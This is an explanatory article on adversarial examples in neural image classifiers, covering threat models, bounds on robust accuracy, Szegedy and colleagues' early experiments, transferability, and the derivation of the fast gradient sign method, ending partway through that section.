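# Adversarial examples in neural networks: discovery, the fast gradient sign method and evaluation with AutoAttack

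## Classifiers, small perturbations and what an attack can prove

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. A neural network labels a picture correctly, then an attacker adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation. The network assigns the altered picture to a different class, often with high confidence, although a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference that matters. Since 2014, when the effect in deep image networks became widely known, researchers have argued about its cause, built attacks that produce it and proposed defenses against it.

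Researchers have also had great trouble measuring whether a defense works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon overturn most papers that propose a defense, and blamed much of this on faulty evaluation. Understanding how an evaluation can go wrong requires knowing what an attack computes and what its failure means.

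### The classifier and its gradient

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it is a vector $x$ of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that assigns each such vector to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

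The last layer gives one raw score per class. These scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, measures how badly the network did. Here the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is correct.

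Training lowers this loss by changing the weights $\theta$, the numbers inside the layers, while the image stays fixed. Back-propagation applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A gradient-based attack instead holds the weights fixed and computes $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. The code that trains the network already contains almost everything the attack needs. For a small color image, this gradient is a vector of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The attacker uses it to change the image in a direction that increases the loss.

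Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, which the standard benchmark sorts into 1,000 classes. Networks commonly receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

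### How large a small change is

To say that a perturbation $\delta$ is small one needs a norm, a function that assigns a length to a vector. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, list three measures in common use. The $l_0$ measure counts the values that changed. The other two matter more here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

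The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the budget lets every value move by up to 8 of those steps, or about 3% of the full range. Suppose that all 3,072 values move by the full amount. The l2 length of the perturbation is then

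$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0314 \times 55.4 \approx 1.74$$

For an image of 3,072 values, an l2 budget of 1.74 admits every perturbation that the l-infinity budget of 8/255 admits, as well as many more concentrated ones. For example, it allows an attack to change three values from 0 to 1 (length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$) and leave the other 3,069 unchanged. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. The size of the image matters too, since changing every value by 8/255 in an ImageNet picture of 150,528 values gives an l2 length of about 12.2.

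### Threat models

A robustness claim is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could paint over the picture. An attack must also stay within the defense's threat model to refute its claim. If a defense claims to withstand l2 perturbations up to 1.5, a successful attack in the l-infinity norm may be useful research, but it refutes the claim only if the perturbation's l2 length is also within 1.5.

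An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class chosen beforehand. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write the untargeted goal as maximizing $\max_{l \neq y} z_l - z_y$, the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one, which becomes positive when the network errs. Reaching one particular target is at least as hard as reaching any wrong class. But an attacker who targets each of the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 in turn also covers the untargeted goal, and sometimes succeeds where a direct untargeted search gets stuck.

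A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be class probabilities or just the winning label. Biggio and Roli object to saying that a black-box attacker knows nothing, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training data looked like. That is often enough to train a substitute network and craft an adversarial example against it, in the hope that the example also fools the original. If it does, the example is said to transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating in the white-box setting and assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers do. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands the black-box ones, because an attacker who has the weights can still run any attack that doesn't need them. A network that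 withstands black-box attacks may still fail against a white-box attack.

The attacker's capability is usually defined by a norm and a budget, which is the most artificial part of the scheme. Someone disguising malware needs the program to keep working and has no reason to care about Euclidean length. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly. They keep them because the quantity is well defined and because a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Biggio and Roli object to searching for the smallest perturbation that works. They argue that finding it shows how sensitive the classifier is, but that a real attacker would use everything the rules permit and aim for the most confident error. They would rather fix a budget, attack as hard as possible within it, and repeat for larger budgets. Most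 of the later literature fixes a budget, though often only one.

With the rules in place, two percentages describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, including none:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_n+\delta) = y_n \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\,\big]$$

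The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A defense is meant to raise this number. The one that comes up most often is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

### Attacks on learned classifiers before 2014

Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer who knows the filter completely. The classifier, naive Bayes, adds up a score for each feature of a message, and the paper computed which changes would bring the total below the threshold with the least effort. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption of complete knowledge. It estimated that a spammer could get half of the currently blocked spam through by adding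 words typical of legitimate mail. This would take 150 words or fewer with no access to the filter, or about 30 after sending it test messages, an early form of black-box attack. Both papers dealt with linear scores, for which the most useful change is easy to identify. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended evasion to non-linear classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input and projecting back whenever a step left the allowed region. The paper attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, including small neural networks. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, and five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. The paper also changed an MNIST "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7".

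### What a search can and cannot settle

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the network on the altered image, confirming that the answer is wrong and measuring the perturbation. If the perturbation is within the budget, the network fails at that input, however the attacker found the image. An unsuccessful attack shows only that one search procedure, with one set of settings, did not find an adversarial example, and one may still exist.

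Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a non-linear detector for PDF malware in 2013 and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy, which suited linear classifiers, got only 0.025% of malicious files past the detector, and they suspected that its non-linearity made it robust. But they later used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues and found that non-linear detectors were vulnerable.

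Gradient attacks can mislead in the same way. When Biggio and colleagues ran plain gradient descent against their neural networks, the networks looked much more robust than the other classifiers because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. For many files, the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. They then added a term that pulled the search toward regions full of legitimate files, and evasion rates against the same networks went up.

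Exhaustive search would remove the doubt, but there are too many images to check. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which allows as many as $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Attacks do far better by following the gradient, but this means they can fail when the gradient is useless.

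An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states that a stronger attack causes more errors and gives a tighter upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof, for each image counted as robust, that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer.

A hypothetical example shows how the two are related. It involves 100 test images, two attacks and a verifier, which is a program that looks for such proofs.

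| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | wrong without any attack | wrong without any attack | – |
| 10 | succeeds | succeeds | – |
| 20 | succeeds | fails | – |
| 15 | fails | succeeds | – |
| 38 | fails | fails | finds a proof |
| 7 | fails | fails | finds no proof |

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly before any attack. Of these, 60 are still classified correctly after attack A, 65 after attack B, and 45 after either one. An image is robust only if every perturbation fails, so a single success by either attack rules it out. The correct upper bound on robust accuracy is therefore 45%, not the 62.5% average or the 60% left by the better attack. Carlini and colleagues ask for this image-by-image count, which is why an ensemble of dissimilar attacks, such as AutoAttack, can give a lower figure than its strongest member. Adding an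 attack can lower the estimate but never raise it.

The verifier puts the lower bound at 38%, so the true robust accuracy is between 38% and 45%. The seven unresolved images may not be failures of the network, because many verifiers analyze a simplified, larger set of outputs than the network can produce, which leaves some robust images without a proof. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) warns that the verified figure depends on the tightness of the verifier as well as on the network.

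Sometimes a network's robust accuracy can be determined exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turns the question of whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget into an optimization problem that a solver can settle. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For each ReLU that could do either within the budget, the method adds a variable that can only be 0 or 1, and the solver works through the combinations until it finds an adversarial example or rules them all out. This is practical only because most ReLUs stay in one state under all allowed perturbations and need no such variable. For one MNIST network at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. The network's robust accuracy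 under that threat model is therefore 95.62%, and no future attack can change that.

Results like that mostly come from small networks or from networks trained to be easy to verify. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) studied networks of the second kind, comparing exact-style lower bounds with the upper bounds from a standard iterated gradient attack. Part of the gap came from weaknesses in the attack. Repairing several of them shifted the measured accuracy by 0.58% to 1.61%, and for one CIFAR-10 network the repaired attack came within 0.46% of the proven bound. Exact verification usually takes too much computation for larger networks with ordinary training, so researchers have to rely on attacks.

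Even a complete proof covers only one norm, one budget and the specific images the verifier checked. Carlini and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee for any other image, including the new images a classifier is meant to handle.

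## The first experiments: searching for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found them in some of the best image classifiers of the time. The paper appeared online in December 2013 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014. ICLR (2024) made it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award because it had helped start research on both attacks and defenses.

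Part of the paper is about whether single units inside a network represent recognizable features, which has little to do with attacks. The rest tests an assumption that seemed safe in computer vision: if a network classifies an image correctly, it also correctly classifies every image within some small distance of it. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the counterexamples closest to the original image.

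### The optimization problem

Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ that returns a label, and a wrong label $l$. The attacker wants the shortest perturbation $r$ that produces this label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition, the pixel box, keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimizer, because a label stays the same until it suddenly switches, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

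$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\|_2 + J(\theta, x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the wrong label $l$, and it is small when the network gives $l$ a high probability. The attack lowers this loss, whereas an untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label.

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the optimizer penalizes the perturbation's length. A large $c$ keeps the perturbation too small to change the label, while a small $c$ lets the label change easily but makes the perturbation longer than necessary. The attacker solves the problem for a series of values (a line search) and keeps the largest $c$ that still produces the label $l$. The paper says to keep the smallest such $c$, which must be a slip, since $c$ multiplies the length. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the method with the squared length and looks for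 the $c$ that gives the shortest successful perturbation.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, describe a version of the search in which the constant multiplies the loss instead, so the lowest value that works is best. They start with a very small constant and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds, starting each run from the last successful perturbation.

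Box-constrained L-BFGS minimizes the function for each value of the constant. It estimates the function's curvature from the last few gradients, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent, and it keeps every pixel value within the allowed range. Such methods usually require too much computation to train a large network, which has many millions of weights. But Tabacof and Valle point out that an attack has only as many unknowns as the image has values, which is 784 for MNIST and 146,523 for the ImageNet network they used.

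The penalty form would give the exact answer if the loss were a convex function of the image, because any local minimum would then be the best point overall. A neural network's loss is not convex and can have many local minima, and L-BFGS stops at whichever one it reaches. Tabacof and Valle add that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier. The images that a linear classifier gets wrong form several regions, one for each wrong class, and their union is generally not convex. Fixing the target label removes this difficulty for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network.

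The L-BFGS search finds a genuine adversarial example, but the length of its perturbation is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. *DeepFool* (2015) found shorter perturbations. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, they averaged 20% of the image's length, compared with 25% for L-BFGS. DeepFool also took 110 milliseconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds.

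### Ostriches and digits

The best-known pictures in Szegedy and colleagues' paper show randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified correctly. Each appears next to an altered copy that looks the same but that AlexNet labeled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508.

In the MNIST experiments, distortion is the root-mean-square change per value, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 / n}$, where $n$ is the number of values. If the AlexNet figure uses the same definition, a typical value changed by about 1.7 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For an input of 150,528 values, this gives an l2 length of about 2.5, roughly a fifth of the 12.2 produced by changing every value by 8/255.

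Szegedy and colleagues also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights that had learned from around 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. With a car detector on top of its last layer, the network recognized photographs of cars but not the altered copies. They report that for every network and image they tried, the search found an adversarial example hard to tell from the original.

The careful measurements all use MNIST and much smaller models. Three were linear classifiers with no hidden layers. Two had two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1. The last had a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a layer of 400 units trained to reconstruct its input. Weight decay discouraged large weights by adding a term $\lambda \sum w^2 / k$ to the training loss, where $k$ is the number of units in the layer. The distortion in the table is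 the average needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%.

| Model | Test error | Average distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 1$ | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid, 100-100-10 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid, 200-200-10 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder, 400-10 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The abstract treats the instability as a property of deep networks, but these numbers don't single out depth. The most accurate linear classifier needed a distortion of 0.062, which falls between the figures for the two sigmoid networks. Geometry gives the distance for a linear classifier directly. Ignoring the pixel box and the other eight classes, the l2 distance from an image of class $y$ to the boundary with class $l$ is

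$$\frac{z_y - z_l}{\|w_y - w_l\|_2}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_l$ are the weight vectors of the two classes. Doubling all the weights and biases doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the distance depends on the pattern of the weights and not on their overall size. Heavy weight decay did push the boundary further away, from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

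Random noise reduced accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations did, even when the noise was far larger. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Accuracy was 0% on adversarial examples for the 200-200-10 network, whose perturbations had a standard deviation of only 0.063. The noise had an l2 length of about 28, compared with about 1.8 for the adversarial perturbation. But noise is spread over all 784 directions, so its component in any one fixed direction is typically only about 1, whereas the attack puts the entire 1.8 into a direction to which the network is sensitive.

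### How well the examples transferred

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each perturbation works only because of chance details of one training run. They gave the adversarial examples made for each MNIST model to all the others. The table shows the error rates in percent for five of the six models. Each row names the model for which they made the examples, with the average distortion in brackets, and each column names the model they tested.

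| Examples made for | Linear, $10^{-4}$ | Linear, $1$ | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, $10^{-4}$ (0.062) | 100 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, $10^{-2}$ (0.10) | 87.1 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, $1$ (0.14) | 71.9 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-100-10 (0.058) | 28.9 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200-10 (0.065) | 38.2 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
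| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| *Gaussian noise (0.1)* | 5.0 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| *Gaussian noise (0.3)* | 15.6 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| *Unmodified images* | 6.7 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The linear classifier with $\lambda = 1$ gets 21.2% of the unmodified images wrong, so its 21.1% error rate on the examples made for the 100-100-10 network is not evidence of transfer. Noise of 0.1 even seems to lower its error to 18.3%, so differences of two or three points in this table probably mean nothing.

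Some of the transfer is clearly real, though. Examples made for the linear classifier with $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ cause errors of 35.9% and 27.3% on the sigmoid networks, and noise of the same size causes none. But the rows are hard to compare because each uses the distortion its own model required. The linear classifiers with strong weight decay needed the largest perturbations, and their examples also transferred best. Size doesn't fully explain transfer, since the autoencoder's examples were larger than those of either sigmoid network but transferred to the 100-100-10 network less often than those made for the 200-200-10 network. Still, the table doesn't separate the effect of a perturbation's size from that of its direction.

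In the second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three sigmoid networks. Network A (100-100-10) and network B (123-456-10) learned from one half, and network C (100-100-10) from the other. All three misclassified about 2% of the test images. The adversarial examples this time came from the test set. Each cell below gives two error rates, the first with the perturbations at their original size, about 0.06, and the second with the same perturbations scaled up to 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues call this a 40% increase, but it is an increase of two thirds.

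| Examples made for | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 / 100 | 26.2 / 98 | 5.9 / 43 |
| B | 6.25 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 5.1 / 22 |
| C | 8.2 / 27 | 8.2 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| *Gaussian noise* | 2.2 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.7 |

Networks A and C have the same architecture but no training images in common. With perturbations at their natural size, the adversarial examples that A always misclassifies cause an error of 5.9% on C, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When the perturbations are enlarged to 0.1, the error on C rises to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of equal size. The direction of the enlarged perturbation, and not just its size, therefore matters even for a network trained on different images.

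Both results make sense because the search looks for the smallest perturbation that changes A's answer, so the perturbed image lies just across A's decision boundary. If C's boundary is slightly further out at that point, C still classifies the image correctly. Pushing the image further in the same direction crosses both boundaries. This supports Biggio and Roli's objection to searching for the smallest perturbation.

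Szegedy and colleagues write that a "relatively large fraction" of examples transfers to networks trained on disjoint data. That is a generous description of the 5% to 8% rates for unscaled examples, though they concede that the effect weakens considerably. They also count any error as a success, so the tables don't show whether two networks give the same wrong answer. Every rate comes from linear classifiers or small networks without convolutions, tested on the centered grayscale digits of MNIST. For AlexNet, the paper reports only first qualitative experiments, so it doesn't show how often the "ostrich" images would fool a second ImageNet network.

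### Multiplying out the layers

To explain how a tiny change at the input can become a large one at the output, Szegedy and colleagues looked at how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. The Lipschitz constant of a layer $\phi_k$ is the smallest number $L_k$ for which

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\|_2 \le L_k \|r\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r$$

The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, and the paper uses a Fourier transform to compute its largest singular value. ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, never increase the distance between two inputs. The constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the bounds for its layers.

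For AlexNet they list bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. They don't multiply them, but the product, ignoring AlexNet's normalization layers, is

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 793{,}000$$

This product is only an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a perturbation. If the correct class leads by 10 in the logits, the vector of logits must move by at least $10/\sqrt{2} \approx 7.1$ to close the gap. The bound therefore guarantees that no perturbation shorter than $7.1 / 793{,}000$, or about 0.000009, can change the answer. The perturbations that the search found were about 2.5 long. The bound doesn't show whether any perturbation between these two lengths can change the answer, and a stable network could have the same product. Szegedy and colleagues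 note that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds don't imply that they exist. They suggest penalizing each layer's bound during training.

The product is so loose because a network would reach it only if the direction that each layer stretches most came out aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs in between left it intact. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method is known. For toy networks with only two inputs, they could approximate it by checking a fine grid of points. For one such network with ten layers, the product of the layer bounds was 19,248 and the grid search gave about 17.

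Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison for the convolutional layers of AlexNet, using a different set of trained weights. The product of the layers' individual bounds was about 2,510. They then computed the most those layers could amplify a small change to each of 500 ImageNet photographs, and the largest value was 1.44. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the difference in output was never more than 0.0073 times the difference in input.

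That last pair of numbers is more informative than the product. AlexNet's features can change about 200 times as fast, per unit of distance, in some direction close to a photograph as they do between any two of the sampled photographs. Zou and colleagues moved images along their most sensitive directions and changed AlexNet's answer with perturbations of roughly 1% of the image's length. So a network can have adversarial examples even when its stretch factor near real images is only about 1. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, had already called the Lipschitz explanation unpersuasive because the constant is a global property, not a local one. Later work bounds the stretch around one image at a time. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen,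 2021) does this for AlexNet.

### Pockets

The results were puzzling because a network that classifies 98% of unseen digits correctly evidently generalizes well, yet almost every one of those digits has a very similar image that the network misclassifies. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, even though a real number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. Similarly, adversarial examples might be near every test image and still almost never appear in a test set. They offered this as a possible explanation and said that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

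The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally right, because a network's logits change continuously with the pixels. If a wrong class has the highest logit at one image, it also has the highest logit at every image close enough to it. Each adversarial example therefore sits inside a small region that has some volume, which a single rational number does not. To test how large these regions are, Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images for two MNIST classifiers and one ImageNet network. They used 125 images for each network and ran 100 random trials per image at each noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move images completely out of the adversarial region. The regions around the original images were even more stable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also concluded in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial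 Examples* that adversarial examples occur in broad, connected regions rather than fine pockets.

Later work also describes a space crowded with wrong answers, though in a different form. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to more than a hundred different ImageNet pictures, make the network assign each one to its own arbitrarily chosen class. With $C$ classes and $n$ pictures, there are $C^n$ possible assignments of targets. If some perturbation exists for every assignment, the neighborhood of an image must contain an enormous number of separate class regions. The paper estimates this number at roughly $10^{100}$, using what it calls a toy theory.

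### Training on the examples

If the pockets are blind spots that ordinary training data never reaches, an obvious remedy is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of it on a 100-100-10 network for MNIST. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached about 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

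These errors were measured on unmodified images, so they show somewhat better generalization, but not whether the trained network had become harder to attack. The gain appeared only when the researchers perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the input images, and trained the layers above on the result. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues later found the evidence on this point inconsistent. Networks whose hidden activations have no upper limit learned to make them very large, so the perturbation had little effect.

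The amount of computation was another obstacle. Each adversarial example required a full L-BFGS optimization, repeated for several values of $c$, and the pool needed new examples throughout training. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this was part of the reason nobody had yet shown that adversarial training could beat dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark.

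## The linear argument and the fast gradient sign method

In December 2014, about a year after the first experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues posted a paper online, later presented at ICLR in 2015, in which they proposed a cause for adversarial examples and derived from it an attack that needed much less computation. They argued that networks are too linear, and that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. Most earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. The linear explanation would also account for the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues had found for linear classifiers.

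### Many small changes, one large one

A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$ from an image $x$ and a weight vector $w$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The choice that raises the score most is $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$, which makes every term equal to $\epsilon |w_i|$. The total shift is $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where the l1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have an average size of $m$, this equals $\epsilon m n$. (The 2015 paper leaves $\epsilon$ out of the perturbation but includes it in the shift. Lecture notes from MIT have it in both places.)

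An MNIST digit has $n = 784$ values. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and each input value can change by at most 0.25, the aligned perturbation moves the score by $0.25 \times 0.01 \times 784 = 1.96$. In a two-class model where a positive score means the first class, a score of 1.5 gives that class a probability of 82%. The attack lowers the score to $-0.46$ and the probability to 39%, so the model predicts the second class.

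Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25. The average effect on the score is zero, because the terms are as likely to be negative as positive. If all the weights have size 0.01, the standard deviation is

$$\epsilon m \sqrt{n} = 0.25 \times 0.01 \times 28 = 0.07$$

Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one has 28 times the effect. The sum grows in proportion to $n$ when all the terms have the same sign, but typically only with $\sqrt{n}$ when the signs are random, because most of the terms cancel. The ratio is therefore $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 150,528 values. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is somewhat smaller. This explains why a network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail against a much fainter chosen pattern.

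An 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sensible classifier should ignore them. But if the average weight magnitude $m$ stays the same while the number of inputs $n$ grows, these differences can add up to a large change in the score. In the MNIST example, a budget of 1/255 moves the score by 0.03. With 150,528 inputs and the same average weight, it moves the score by 5.9.

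The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight magnitude $m$ stays the same. Suppose an MNIST digit is enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels by replacing each pixel with four copies. If the classifier's weights are copied in the same way and divided by four, its scores don't change. It now has 3,136 inputs and an average weight of 0.0025, so the worst shift at a budget of 0.25 is still 1.96, while the typical shift from random noise falls to 0.035. Extra dimensions widen the gap between chosen and random perturbations, but they don't by themselves make the chosen one more harmful. A linear classifier is vulnerable when $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is large compared with the scores it normally produces.

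### Deriving the attack

A network's loss is not a linear function of the image, but over a short distance its gradient gives a linear approximation:

$$J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The only part that depends on $\delta$ has the same form as $w \cdot \delta$, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning therefore gives the best perturbation within the budget:

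$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Every pixel whose derivative is positive goes up by $\epsilon$ and every pixel whose derivative is negative goes down by $\epsilon$. The size of the derivative doesn't matter, so a pixel with almost no influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one. If the approximation were exact, the loss would rise by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x J\|_1$. (Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as linearizing the loss around the current weights, but the weights stay fixed and the approximation is in the image.)

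FGSM requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network, far less computation than the L-BFGS search. It changes every image by the maximum amount allowed, much as Biggio and Roli later recommended, rather than looking for the smallest perturbation that works. The resulting image can contain pixel values outside the valid range. CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), has an option to clip them.

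Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect the approximation to hold over useful distances. Designers make networks nearly linear on purpose, because such networks are easier to train. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, consists of linear pieces. Even sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, usually work best when training keeps them in the nearly linear middle. If this near-linearity is the source of the weakness, it makes networks easy to fool as well as easier to train.

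### What one step does to trained networks

The paper's best-known picture is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.007$, it labeled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two versions look identical. It labeled the pattern of signs alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

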